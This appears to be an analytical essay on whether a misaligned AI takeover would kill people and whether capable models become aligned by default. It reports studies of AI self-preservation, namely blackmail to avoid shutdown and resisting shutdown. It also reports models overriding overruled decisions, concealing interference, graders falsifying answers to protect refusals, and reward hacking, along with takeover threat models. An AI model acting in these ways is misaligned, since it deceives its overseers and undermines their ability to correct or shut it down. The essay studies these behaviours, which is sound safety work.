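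*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people are powerful enough to wipe out bees but have a selfish interest in protecting them because bees pollinate crops. But the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. Soares expects a capable enough AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. Bees are safe from this because nobody can yet build a cheap replacement for them. Trade might therefore protect people for as long as a system depends on them, but the opening assumption was that it no longer does.

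*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a LessWrong post, makes the more speculative argument that a superintelligence might spare people to protect its chances of trading with other civilizations. According to the post, it could never rule out someday meeting one, and if it had killed its creators, the other civilization might see it as a threat and refuse to cooperate. Keeping people alive would be an easy precaution. The post also raises serious objections to the argument. A distant civilization may be unable to check whether the people are really alive and well, so the superintelligence could kill them and fake the evidence. And if sparing people takes almost no sacrifice, it doesn't demonstrate much restraint.

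The system might also store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens later, a possibility that Soares accepts as plausible. Most people would consider that death. None of this can be dismissed outright, because the insurance would use so few of the system's resources. But it depends on guesses about aliens, and studying current AI systems will do little to test them.

### Slight concern for people

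Much less has to go right for people to survive if the system cares about them even slightly. Christiano writes in a comment under Soares's post that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on many causes, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. A system that developed around people could care about them a little in many ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't care at all.

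Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling humans. He doubts that this would save anyone, because the system might prefer an improved copy. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who want to preserve nature might still change it if they could, for example by getting rid of parasites that cause agony. A superintelligence that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change people in some ways.

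Even if a superintelligence wanted free people to get what they want, the result could be bad. It might grant every wish within a small budget, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples of how wide the range of outcomes is, not as predictions.

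They are right that "caring a little" covers many things nobody would want, but some kinds of concern are less fragile than their examples suggest. A commenter under Soares's post proposes that AI systems may learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, which would give them a reason to leave people alone without any notion of an ideal human. A system with this motive wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it would respect the boundaries of intelligent octopuses as it would those of humans. It would also have a reason to stop when people objected to its help, so it could avoid many mistakes even without the right theory of human welfare. It is an open question whether training produces anything like this.

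A superintelligence with the right motive would also have to act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities that have little to do with their other activities, even when doing so would take little effort. He thinks a superintelligence probably wouldn't have this problem, but doesn't rule it out. He also expects that a tiny amount of concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might significantly improve a system's chances of success.

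### Survival without control

People could survive a takeover and still permanently lose control of their future. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, uses "existential risk" to cover extinction, a population drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves humans unable to make meaningful choices about their destiny. The arguments about sunlight and slight concern address whether people would live, and they give much less reason to expect that people would remain in charge.

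A reader's comment under Greenblatt's notes describes how a system could spare everyone and give them nothing else. Suppose it assigns a value of −1 to killing a person, 10 to a star that people control and 1,000 to a star that it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But it would never hand people a single star, because it would lose 990 units by doing that. The reader thinks there is only about a 1 percent chance that a system would spare people because it had preferences like these.

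*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, treats this kind of survival as the expected outcome if sparing people takes almost no resources and the system is slightly aligned. It argues that a superintelligence that keeps humanity alive would have no reason to do it badly, within whatever resources it sets aside. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, however, warns that the system might keep people alive in conditions they wouldn't consider worth living in.

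How much the distinction matters depends on what someone cares about. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether a few people would survive somewhere, because he cares mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good grounds. This objection seems fair. Greenblatt himself doesn't think the difference should change what anyone does now, since a takeover would be terrible either way.

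Loss of control matters more than extinction to whether people can find out in time, because a system could take control permanently and still let people live for another thousand years. Evidence that sparing people would take few resources makes the possible outcomes less grim, but it doesn't give people more time to learn whether the system is benevolent.

### Small differences in goals

Even a slight motive to keep people alive could greatly improve their chances, by Greenblatt's estimates. If misaligned AI systems have taken over, he puts the chance that they have such a motive, whether from concern or from trade, at about 85 percent. He thinks it would fail to protect people from industrial expansion about 20 percent of the time, which leaves them protected in about 68 percent of cases (0.85 × 0.8). The reader who proposed the values for stars thinks the chance of any such motive is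 at most 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, with the same failure rate, people would be protected in 12 percent of cases.

After adjusting for stronger motives and adding deaths from other causes, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average. He says these are rough guesses. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered that estimate to about a third, and then to perhaps 20 percent.

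A motive this small would be very hard to test for. In ordinary work, being considerate to people barely interferes with a system's other goals and usually helps with the task, so a system that cares slightly about people and one that doesn't care at all would behave alike. If protecting people meant giving up 1 percent of what the system wants, both systems would refuse, and the tester might conclude that neither would ever spare anyone. To tell them apart, the tester would need to offer a believable choice in which sparing people meant giving up about a billionth of everything the system could ever get. A strong wish to harm people, or a strong concern for them, should be easier to notice because it would affect many everyday choices, unless the system was hiding it.

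The kind of concern is as hard to test as the amount. A system whose goal is to protect people as they are may act just like one whose goal is to protect an altered version of them, until the second system is able to alter them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a slight concern would survive once a system began to reflect on its goals and modify itself. If they are right, even a perfect measurement of a weaker system's concern could be out of date by the time people's lives depended on that concern.

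## The theoretical case that more capable systems will be better aligned

Whether a superintelligence would care about people, even slightly, depends on where its goals come from. Researchers who expect capable systems to be well aligned give several reasons. Intelligence might lead a system to morality, or training on human writing might give it human values. Developers and customers might reject systems that behave badly, and each aligned system might help people align the next one. Any of these reasons could be wrong even if another is right, and they lead to different predictions about existing models.

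### Moral convergence

The most ambitious argument is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize what is good and act on it. If that is true, the orthogonality thesis is wrong, at least in practice, and nobody needs to work out how to give a superintelligence good goals. Leonard Dung examines two versions of the argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and rejects both.

One version of the case treats moral thinking as part of thinking in general. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a being better than humans at every other kind of reasoning should be better at moral reasoning too, and should be able to ask whether making paperclips is a worthwhile goal. The philosopher Peter Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that intelligence and moral thinking are connected. He suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond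 to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, a system that became superintelligent would normally become sensitive to moral considerations too.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence that only wanted paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, because doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

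People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a machine wouldn't. He suggests that humans' final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since people have gone on hunger strike for causes that somebody argued them into. His better answer is that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, developers choose the reward, and the system gets good at earning it whether or not the reward makes sense. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended, and their own reasoning had no part in choosing that goal.

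The other version of the argument comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is. According to Dung, Olle Häggström claims that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral if three things were true. The first is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that moral skepticism is false, so those truths are knowable and a superintelligence would know them. The third is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

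Many experts accept at least one of these premises. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 percent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even from all three premises. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no desire to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be such people, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, because a genuine judgment would come with some motivation. Dung doesn't find this comforting, because they could say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into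 paperclips.

Dung's reply succeeds because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and people would die whether or not the superintelligence's judgments counted as moral. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgments necessarily motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override this motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal in that sense.

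Moral convergence wouldn't guarantee human survival either. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and he thinks we probably shouldn't resist it in that case. People who rely on convergence therefore also assume that keeping humans alive is morally right.

If the argument applied to existing models, those that reason better about ethics should also behave better, even if nobody trained them to. It should also be hard to make a capable model pursue bad ends without making it less capable. But Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that was just as smart. A defender could answer that convergence begins only at some higher level of intelligence. That might be true, but no existing model could confirm it, and people would find out only by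 building a system above that level.

### Values learned from human writing

Dung leaves open whether a system can learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks only through certain kinds of training, and whether those kinds limit which goals it can end up with. Language models are an interesting case because they begin by learning to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining.

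Bengio, LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still debating in 2019 whether people would ever get AI to understand human values, according to Transformer. A leading system of that period, AlphaGo Zero, had mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* whether a powerful enough system might pick up human values simply by learning from data. He thought developers could plausibly end up with aligned AI this way, without any special method, but gave it only about a 10 percent chance.

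Harry Law makes a much more confident case in *Alignment By Default?*, a Cosmos Institute essay from April 2026. To predict what someone will write after a friend breaks a promise, a model has to represent that promises bind people, and that an excuse accepts a rule while asking for an exception. A model that predicts text well therefore learns a great deal about how people judge one another. Developers then use examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant, and Law thinks this stage, called post-training, mostly selects among patterns of behavior the model has already learned. He accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract, but argues that we should expect partial alignment by default in systems trained on human writing.

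Garriga-Alonso reaches a similar view by looking at how models behave. He says it is really difficult to make them dishonest or evil without retraining them. One of his examples is a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. In the test, a ChatGPT-powered trading agent receives a tip about a coming merger. A colleague warns the agent about insider trading, a manager says everyone is counting on it, and the agent makes the illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model was responding to a hint that it should trade. It almost never behaved this way when the instructions strongly discouraged such behavior, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it.

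This is good evidence for his claim that the model was trying to do what people wanted, but poor evidence of benevolence, since a model that cared about the law or about other traders for its own reasons wouldn't have complied almost every time. He says his thesis is about "intent-alignment", meaning that a model tries to do what its developers intend. An intent-aligned superintelligence would be safe only if its developers' intentions were.

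*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested more directly whether writing about AI shapes a model's behavior. The researchers trained four fairly small language models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, the assistant was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The researchers had other models write millions of documents about AI systems in such situations, but kept some questions out of this process to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

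| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, on topics the new documents covered | Misaligned choices, on questions kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents made up only about 1 percent of the training data, but their effect lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

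These results support the claim that models pick up tendencies from what people write, but they weaken the claim that those tendencies are good by default. Ordinary writing about AI made the models worse, presumably because so much of it describes AI systems that turn on people. Researchers had to add the examples of better behavior. The questions were also multiple choice, so the models gave up nothing by picking the nicer answer.

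The main objection to learning values from text is that an AI can understand a value without having it as a goal. In *learning societal values from law as part of an agi*, a LessWrong discussion of whether AI could learn human values from the law, a critic grants that an AI may understand what people want, but says the lethal difficulty is that by default "it's very unlikely to care". Law himself raises the same objection when he says that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. He answers that a model trained on the full range of human judgment has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work.

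This answer explains equally well why developers can easily turn a model into a pleasant assistant and why Leike could easily turn one into a villain. Law concedes that a little hostile retraining can remove the good behavior. He also suggests that a system whose skill consists of using human norms may be unable to remain indifferent to them. Con artists are a counterexample, because they use a very good understanding of promises and trust to rob people.

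The influence of human writing may also weaken as models improve. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) describes a model as able to play many characters, including good and bad AIs from fiction. Human writing contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a model has to guess how one would behave. A weak model can try to play one but will do it badly. As the model gets smarter, training for results will increasingly favor characters based on its own guess. Hubinger expects that some of these characters could be misaligned and much better at hiding it.

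A commenter under Garriga-Alonso's post argued that friendly conversation and honest reasoning are good evidence that a model isn't pursuing nonsensical goals, but much weaker evidence that its idea of people living well matches ours. Garriga-Alonso agreed that a superintelligence with present models' understanding of living well would kill everyone. He expects that understanding to improve as models grow more intelligent, because a model that already cares about morality should look for a better version of it. His case therefore depends on models correcting their own values as well as on what they learn from human writing.

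Law says it would count against his view if models fresh from pretraining showed no particular tendency toward human behavior, however people prompted them, or if developers could align a system never trained on human data as easily as they align a language model. He also expects alignment to improve somewhat without extra safety work, as larger models learn richer representations of human norms, and he expects failures to resemble human ones, such as bluffing, flattery and cutting corners.

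The last prediction is easy to satisfy and not very reassuring. Law writes that models "inherit all of us", and some people seek power and get rid of anyone in their way. A system could take control of the world for entirely human reasons, and that failure of alignment would still fit his prediction about what such failures look like.

### Selection by developers and customers

Developers can reject a model that behaves badly, and customers can stop paying for one. A company whose assistant deletes files or lies about its work should lose business, so developers have a commercial reason to make each generation more reliable than the last. *Senses of Alignment By Default* includes this argument as one step on its scale, and treats it as more plausible while people can easily see the harm a system does and less plausible once risks become catastrophic, spread out or slow to appear.

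Models improved in 2025 in ways we would expect if this argument were right. Leike recalls worrying early that year about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, because one often cheated on tests of its code and another often lied. Anthropic tracks such problems with automated auditing, in which researchers give one model a scenario to investigate, that model tries to get a second to misbehave, and a third judges the result. By this measure, the company's September models were much better aligned than its May models, and its November model was better still. Leike says that models from OpenAI and Google also improved around the same time. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

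However, selection works only on behavior that somebody checks. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models. Fifty behave well everywhere, 30 misbehave everywhere, and 20 misbehave only where nobody will notice. Testing removes the 30, so the share of good models rises from 50 percent to 71 percent (50 out of 70). More tests of the same kind will not raise it further, because all 70 remaining models pass them, including the 20 that misbehave unnoticed.

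Training complicates this because developers usually fix a bad model instead of discarding it. The fix might make the model good, or it might teach the model to misbehave only when unobserved, and in either case the model would pass the test.

One reader of Garriga-Alonso's post, for example, had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it apparently couldn't read, and it invented some. When he insisted on real quotations, it invented more. He called this lying, because the answers seemed designed to please him. Another reader replied that a model filling in missing text will naturally produce something plausible, with no intention to deceive. Which of them was right hardly matters for selection, because an invented quotation satisfies any customer who doesn't look it up, so customers put little pressure on companies to prevent it.

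Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models show "mundane misalignment" that could become catastrophic if nobody fixes it, according to the newsletter *monday ai radar 22*. Law describes the pattern behind such complaints, in which models oversell unfinished work and cheat on tasks that are hard to check. He compares the models to overworked, poorly supervised employees and recommends better supervision and incentives. That seems sensible as long as people can do the supervising, but it doesn't solve the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which Hubinger says still lies ahead.

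Customers might also reward the wrong things. Hubinger expects companies to train systems for lucrative tasks such as running a business over long periods. A system that does well in this training will be good at gathering resources and influence. It may also develop lasting goals of its own and pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes them. Further training that rewards only results would then do nothing to change those goals, because the system would do what earned the reward whatever its goals were. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route to catastrophe a 20 to 25 percent chance, and he still considers it the most worrying one.

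A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post adds that a truly moral AI would refuse to fill the internet with junk, so companies wouldn't find such an AI profitable. Russell doubts that the incentives are strong enough even to prevent disaster. According to Transformer, he thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

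If selection were producing good goals, failures should become rarer both where developers look for them and where they don't. If it were producing only good behavior under observation, failures should decline faster where developers look. Researchers can check for this gap by keeping some tests secret from developers, but a test stops working for this purpose once developers start fixing the failures it finds.

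Leike offers some evidence that the improvement was real. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5, its November model, much more aware of being tested. After the company removed that data, the model became less aware of tests and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it recognized the tests, it would probably have behaved worse. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model at a capability level where people could still read and understand what it did.

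### Self-correction and drift

Once people can no longer check a system's work, other AI systems might do it. Garriga-Alonso proposes using each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. In the discussion under his post, he framed this as a proof by induction: current models are aligned, and each aligned model can supervise a successor that is only a little smarter, so all later models will be aligned too. He immediately called this "still a wrong argument", because the process could be unstable. But he expects it to be stable, since a good agent that became more competent would try hard to stay good.

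Leike's version is less demanding. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to align a superintelligence for them. People could still read and understand the work of a model at that level.

The opposing hypothesis is drift, which holds that repeated modification gradually moves a system away from alignment even if nobody intends it. The blog post *Making alignment a law of the universe* gives a reason to expect this. Knowledge of gravity is useful for almost any goal, so a system that gets gravity wrong will run into trouble and have a reason to correct itself. Being aligned with people isn't as generally useful, so a system with slightly wrong values may never encounter anything that reveals the mistake.

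The point is correct about outside pressure, but a system that wanted to be aligned, the kind Garriga-Alonso has in mind, would have its own reason to look for mistakes in its values. One of his readers objected that if a model's values match human values in ordinary situations but differ from them in extreme ones, it would have no reason to want different values. It would check its successor against its own standard, and the successor would pass. Garriga-Alonso accepted that it made more sense to talk about corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system. A corrigible system with somewhat wrong values would still help people fix them.

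A simple model shows what is at stake. Let xₙ be the distance between the goals of the n-th generation and the goals people intended. Each round of changes adds an error d, and correction removes a fraction k of the error already there:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₙ + d.

If d is 1 and k is 0.2, the error levels off at d/k = 5. If k is 0, the error grows by 1 each generation and reaches 50 after 50 generations. Self-correction therefore doesn't require perfect copying, but the correction has to offset the error that each generation adds. A system that became harder to understand as it improved might have a larger d and a smaller k in each generation, so the error might never level off.

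Correction also needs a fixed standard. Suppose each model compares its successor only with itself and removes 80 percent of any new difference. If each new difference is 1 unit in the same direction, the remaining 0.2 units per generation add up to 10 units after 50 generations, though no single comparison would look alarming. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving systems aligned, therefore measures each version against the first model rather than the previous one.

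Several experiments have looked for drift in self-evolving agents, AI systems that use their own experience to make lasting changes to their memory, tools, instructions or internal parameters. *SEABench* (2026) compares such agents with unchanged versions over the same 3,435 attempts. The evolved agents usually completed more ordinary tasks, but they had 1,105 safety failures (32 percent), compared with 833 (24 percent) for the unchanged agents. Evolution didn't always make the agents less safe, since in 242 cases only the unchanged agent failed, compared with 514 in which only the evolved one did.

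*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from benign tasks, in runs of up to 800 steps. Giving them experience of refusing bad requests reduced unsafe behavior but made them refuse too much. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar decline in models that write their own practice problems and train on them. It suggests that training for ability can easily overwrite safe behavior that was shallow to begin with.

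A self-improving system can also keep an error after the conditions that caused it are gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both an agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The researchers gave the system tasks that rewarded skipping the security check that confirms a website's identity, and it added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks that didn't reward skipping the check.

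These results are strong evidence that good behavior doesn't persist without effort. They are weaker evidence about Garriga-Alonso's proposal, because most of these systems were mainly meant to get better at tasks, and few had a capable, aligned supervisor looking for damage. In the simple model, this means k was close to zero. The improvement Leike reports in 2025 shows what can happen when a company works on correction and people can still judge the results. Neither kind of evidence shows how large k will be when AI systems do the correcting and no person can follow what they do.

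Self-correction would work only if the first supervisor were aligned well enough to correct its successor toward what people intended, rather than toward its own mistakes, and could notice subtle errors. A reader of Leike's essay doubts that closely related models could notice such errors. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, but a field that relied on copies of one model might repeat the same mistake everywhere. Models with different origins would help only if they missed different errors.

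Drift would prevail if every update rewarded capability while the standard for good behavior shifted along with the system. There is some evidence that a force pulls models back, though not necessarily toward alignment. Law cites a 2024 study which found that models tend to return to their pretraining behavior when later training stops or contradicts what came before. This would move a model back toward the whole range of human writing, including the parts post-training was meant to suppress.

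Drift might also end with the system holding bad goals. A capable system with lasting goals has a reason to protect them, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, and to pass them on to its successor. This would provide the stability Garriga-Alonso hopes for if the goals were good, but bad goals would be just as stable, and people would have lost their chance to correct the system.

Researchers can already test some of this by planting a small flaw in a model, letting that model help train its successors, and seeing whether the flaw fades or spreads. If the models correct themselves, their distance from the original goals should level off over many generations, even for flaws that nobody told the supervising model about, whereas if they drift, it should keep growing. The security experiment comes fairly close to such a test, and the flaw survived. However, Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems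 that reuse an improved method of self-improvement have focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints and human control also survive.

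## Experiments on self-preservation and on how training shapes goals

Researchers have tested the predictions about self-preservation by putting models in invented situations where someone is about to replace them or switch them off. They have also trained models to do one narrow thing, such as cheating on programming tasks, and checked whether the models' other behavior changed. Because the researchers control the conditions, they can change one at a time and see what causes the behavior.

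### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model had an ordinary business task at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*).

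In an experiment on 16 models, several, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive called off a shutdown. Most of the 16 engaged in blackmail, corporate spying or something similar. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals. Instructing the models not to do these things made the behavior rarer but didn't stop it. Anthropic said it had not seen anything like this in real use.

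Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were playing along with a test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody assigned the model its belief, and the runs in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more direct experiment, in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 percent to about 7 percent. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

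In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but they now mostly blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools to do a job. The researchers think that because the model had no training for such a situation, it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in that story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

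If this is right, some of the blackmail came from imitation rather than from the reasoning Omohundro described. But the two are hard to separate. One model produced the argument that its decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. This is Omohundro's argument, but a model could also produce it by imitating rebellious AIs in novels.

### Avoiding shutdown

Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through a series of math problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered further problems. Chin reports that in early trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

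The full study covered 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When instructed to comply, GPT-5 resisted in 0 percent of runs, o3 in 2 percent and Grok 4 in 72 percent. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers made clear that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that accepting shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

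In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a reply from Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that unclear instructions explain the resistance. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than going straight to shutdown as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers first. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

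| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Runs in which it went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| No warning before the shutdown message | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Accepting shutdown took priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to accept it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would permanently replace it | 100% |
| No special instructions, but the shutdown came after it had finished the task | 100% |

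Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in tests of 500 runs.

The user had asked the model to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it couldn't do both. In 89 percent of the runs where it was warned but didn't comply, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this test is too sensitive to wording to reveal whether models want to survive. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

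According to Chin, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. This is harder to explain as an effort to finish the task, because a permanent shutdown interrupts a math problem no more than a temporary one does. The prospect of replacement did not change Gemini's behavior, but Gemini had very clear instructions. Perhaps replacement matters only when the instructions leave a model some room to choose.

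A critic in the discussion under the DeepMind post objected that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. The model can work out afresh in every session that it must stay on to do its job, so it doesn't need a lasting wish to survive. Nanda replied that if people can choose a model's goal in each session, they can also tell it to put accepting shutdown first. The critic thought this would fix only one bad behavior at a time, while training on longer tasks strengthened the underlying reasoning.

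The evidence favors Nanda's view for the models in these tests, because a few sentences of clear instructions removed the resistance. But his remedy works only if a model gives those instructions more weight than its other goals, which a superintelligence might not do.

Another reader pointed to a version of Anthropic's blackmail test whose results are hard to explain by unclear instructions. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them, through the emails, that the replacement would have the same goals. Most models blackmailed anyway. Some distrusted the claim about the replacement, and others simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup all contributed.

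Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is little reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade tested models on one task, in which no significant harm was possible, and once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. His reading is reasonable for models given clear instructions. The results without clear instructions are less reassuring because the three models that resisted so often were also the three most capable, although three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

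### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 0 percent on the original blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for other failures in newer models, running each model 20 times in each simulated job.

In one job, a model at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed interference in 200 runs, but each sometimes overrode the team openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

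In a separate scenario, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to preserve its memory and hid this from its operator, despite instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. Lynch and colleagues describe one transcript without reporting how often the behavior occurred, so the transcript shows only that it can happen.

They also ran a more tightly controlled experiment relevant to Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction that systems will protect their goals. Models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and graded only whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no. The researchers varied what they told the grader about how they would use its answer.

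As a grader, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time when it was told that answering "no" would train future models not to refuse. Its error rate fell to 17 percent when it was told instead that answering "yes" would strengthen such refusals through training. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent. Each figure comes from 90 attempts. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

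Graders from other companies gave wrong answers much less often, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. When the researchers added an option to decline, Claude models mostly chose it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 27 percent of the time.

These models protected humane values, which may encourage people hoping for a benevolent superintelligence. But a model that falsifies a record to protect a good value might do the same for a mistaken one. Developers would then be using altered records to correct the next model, and they might not notice the mistake until it was too late.

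### How bad training spreads

Developers often can't reward exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to check, such as whether a model's code passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the job, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code. If nobody notices, training reinforces the cheating just as it would reinforce honest work.

This could affect much more than programming because of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original team fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

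The original study found no such effect when users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational reasons, which suggests that the purpose of the code matters. One possible explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would behave as the one in the examples does. An assistant that secretly harms its users is probably bad in other ways, but there is no reason to expect that of one that helps a teacher demonstrate a security flaw.

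In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking can also make models broadly misaligned. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Models trained this way still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

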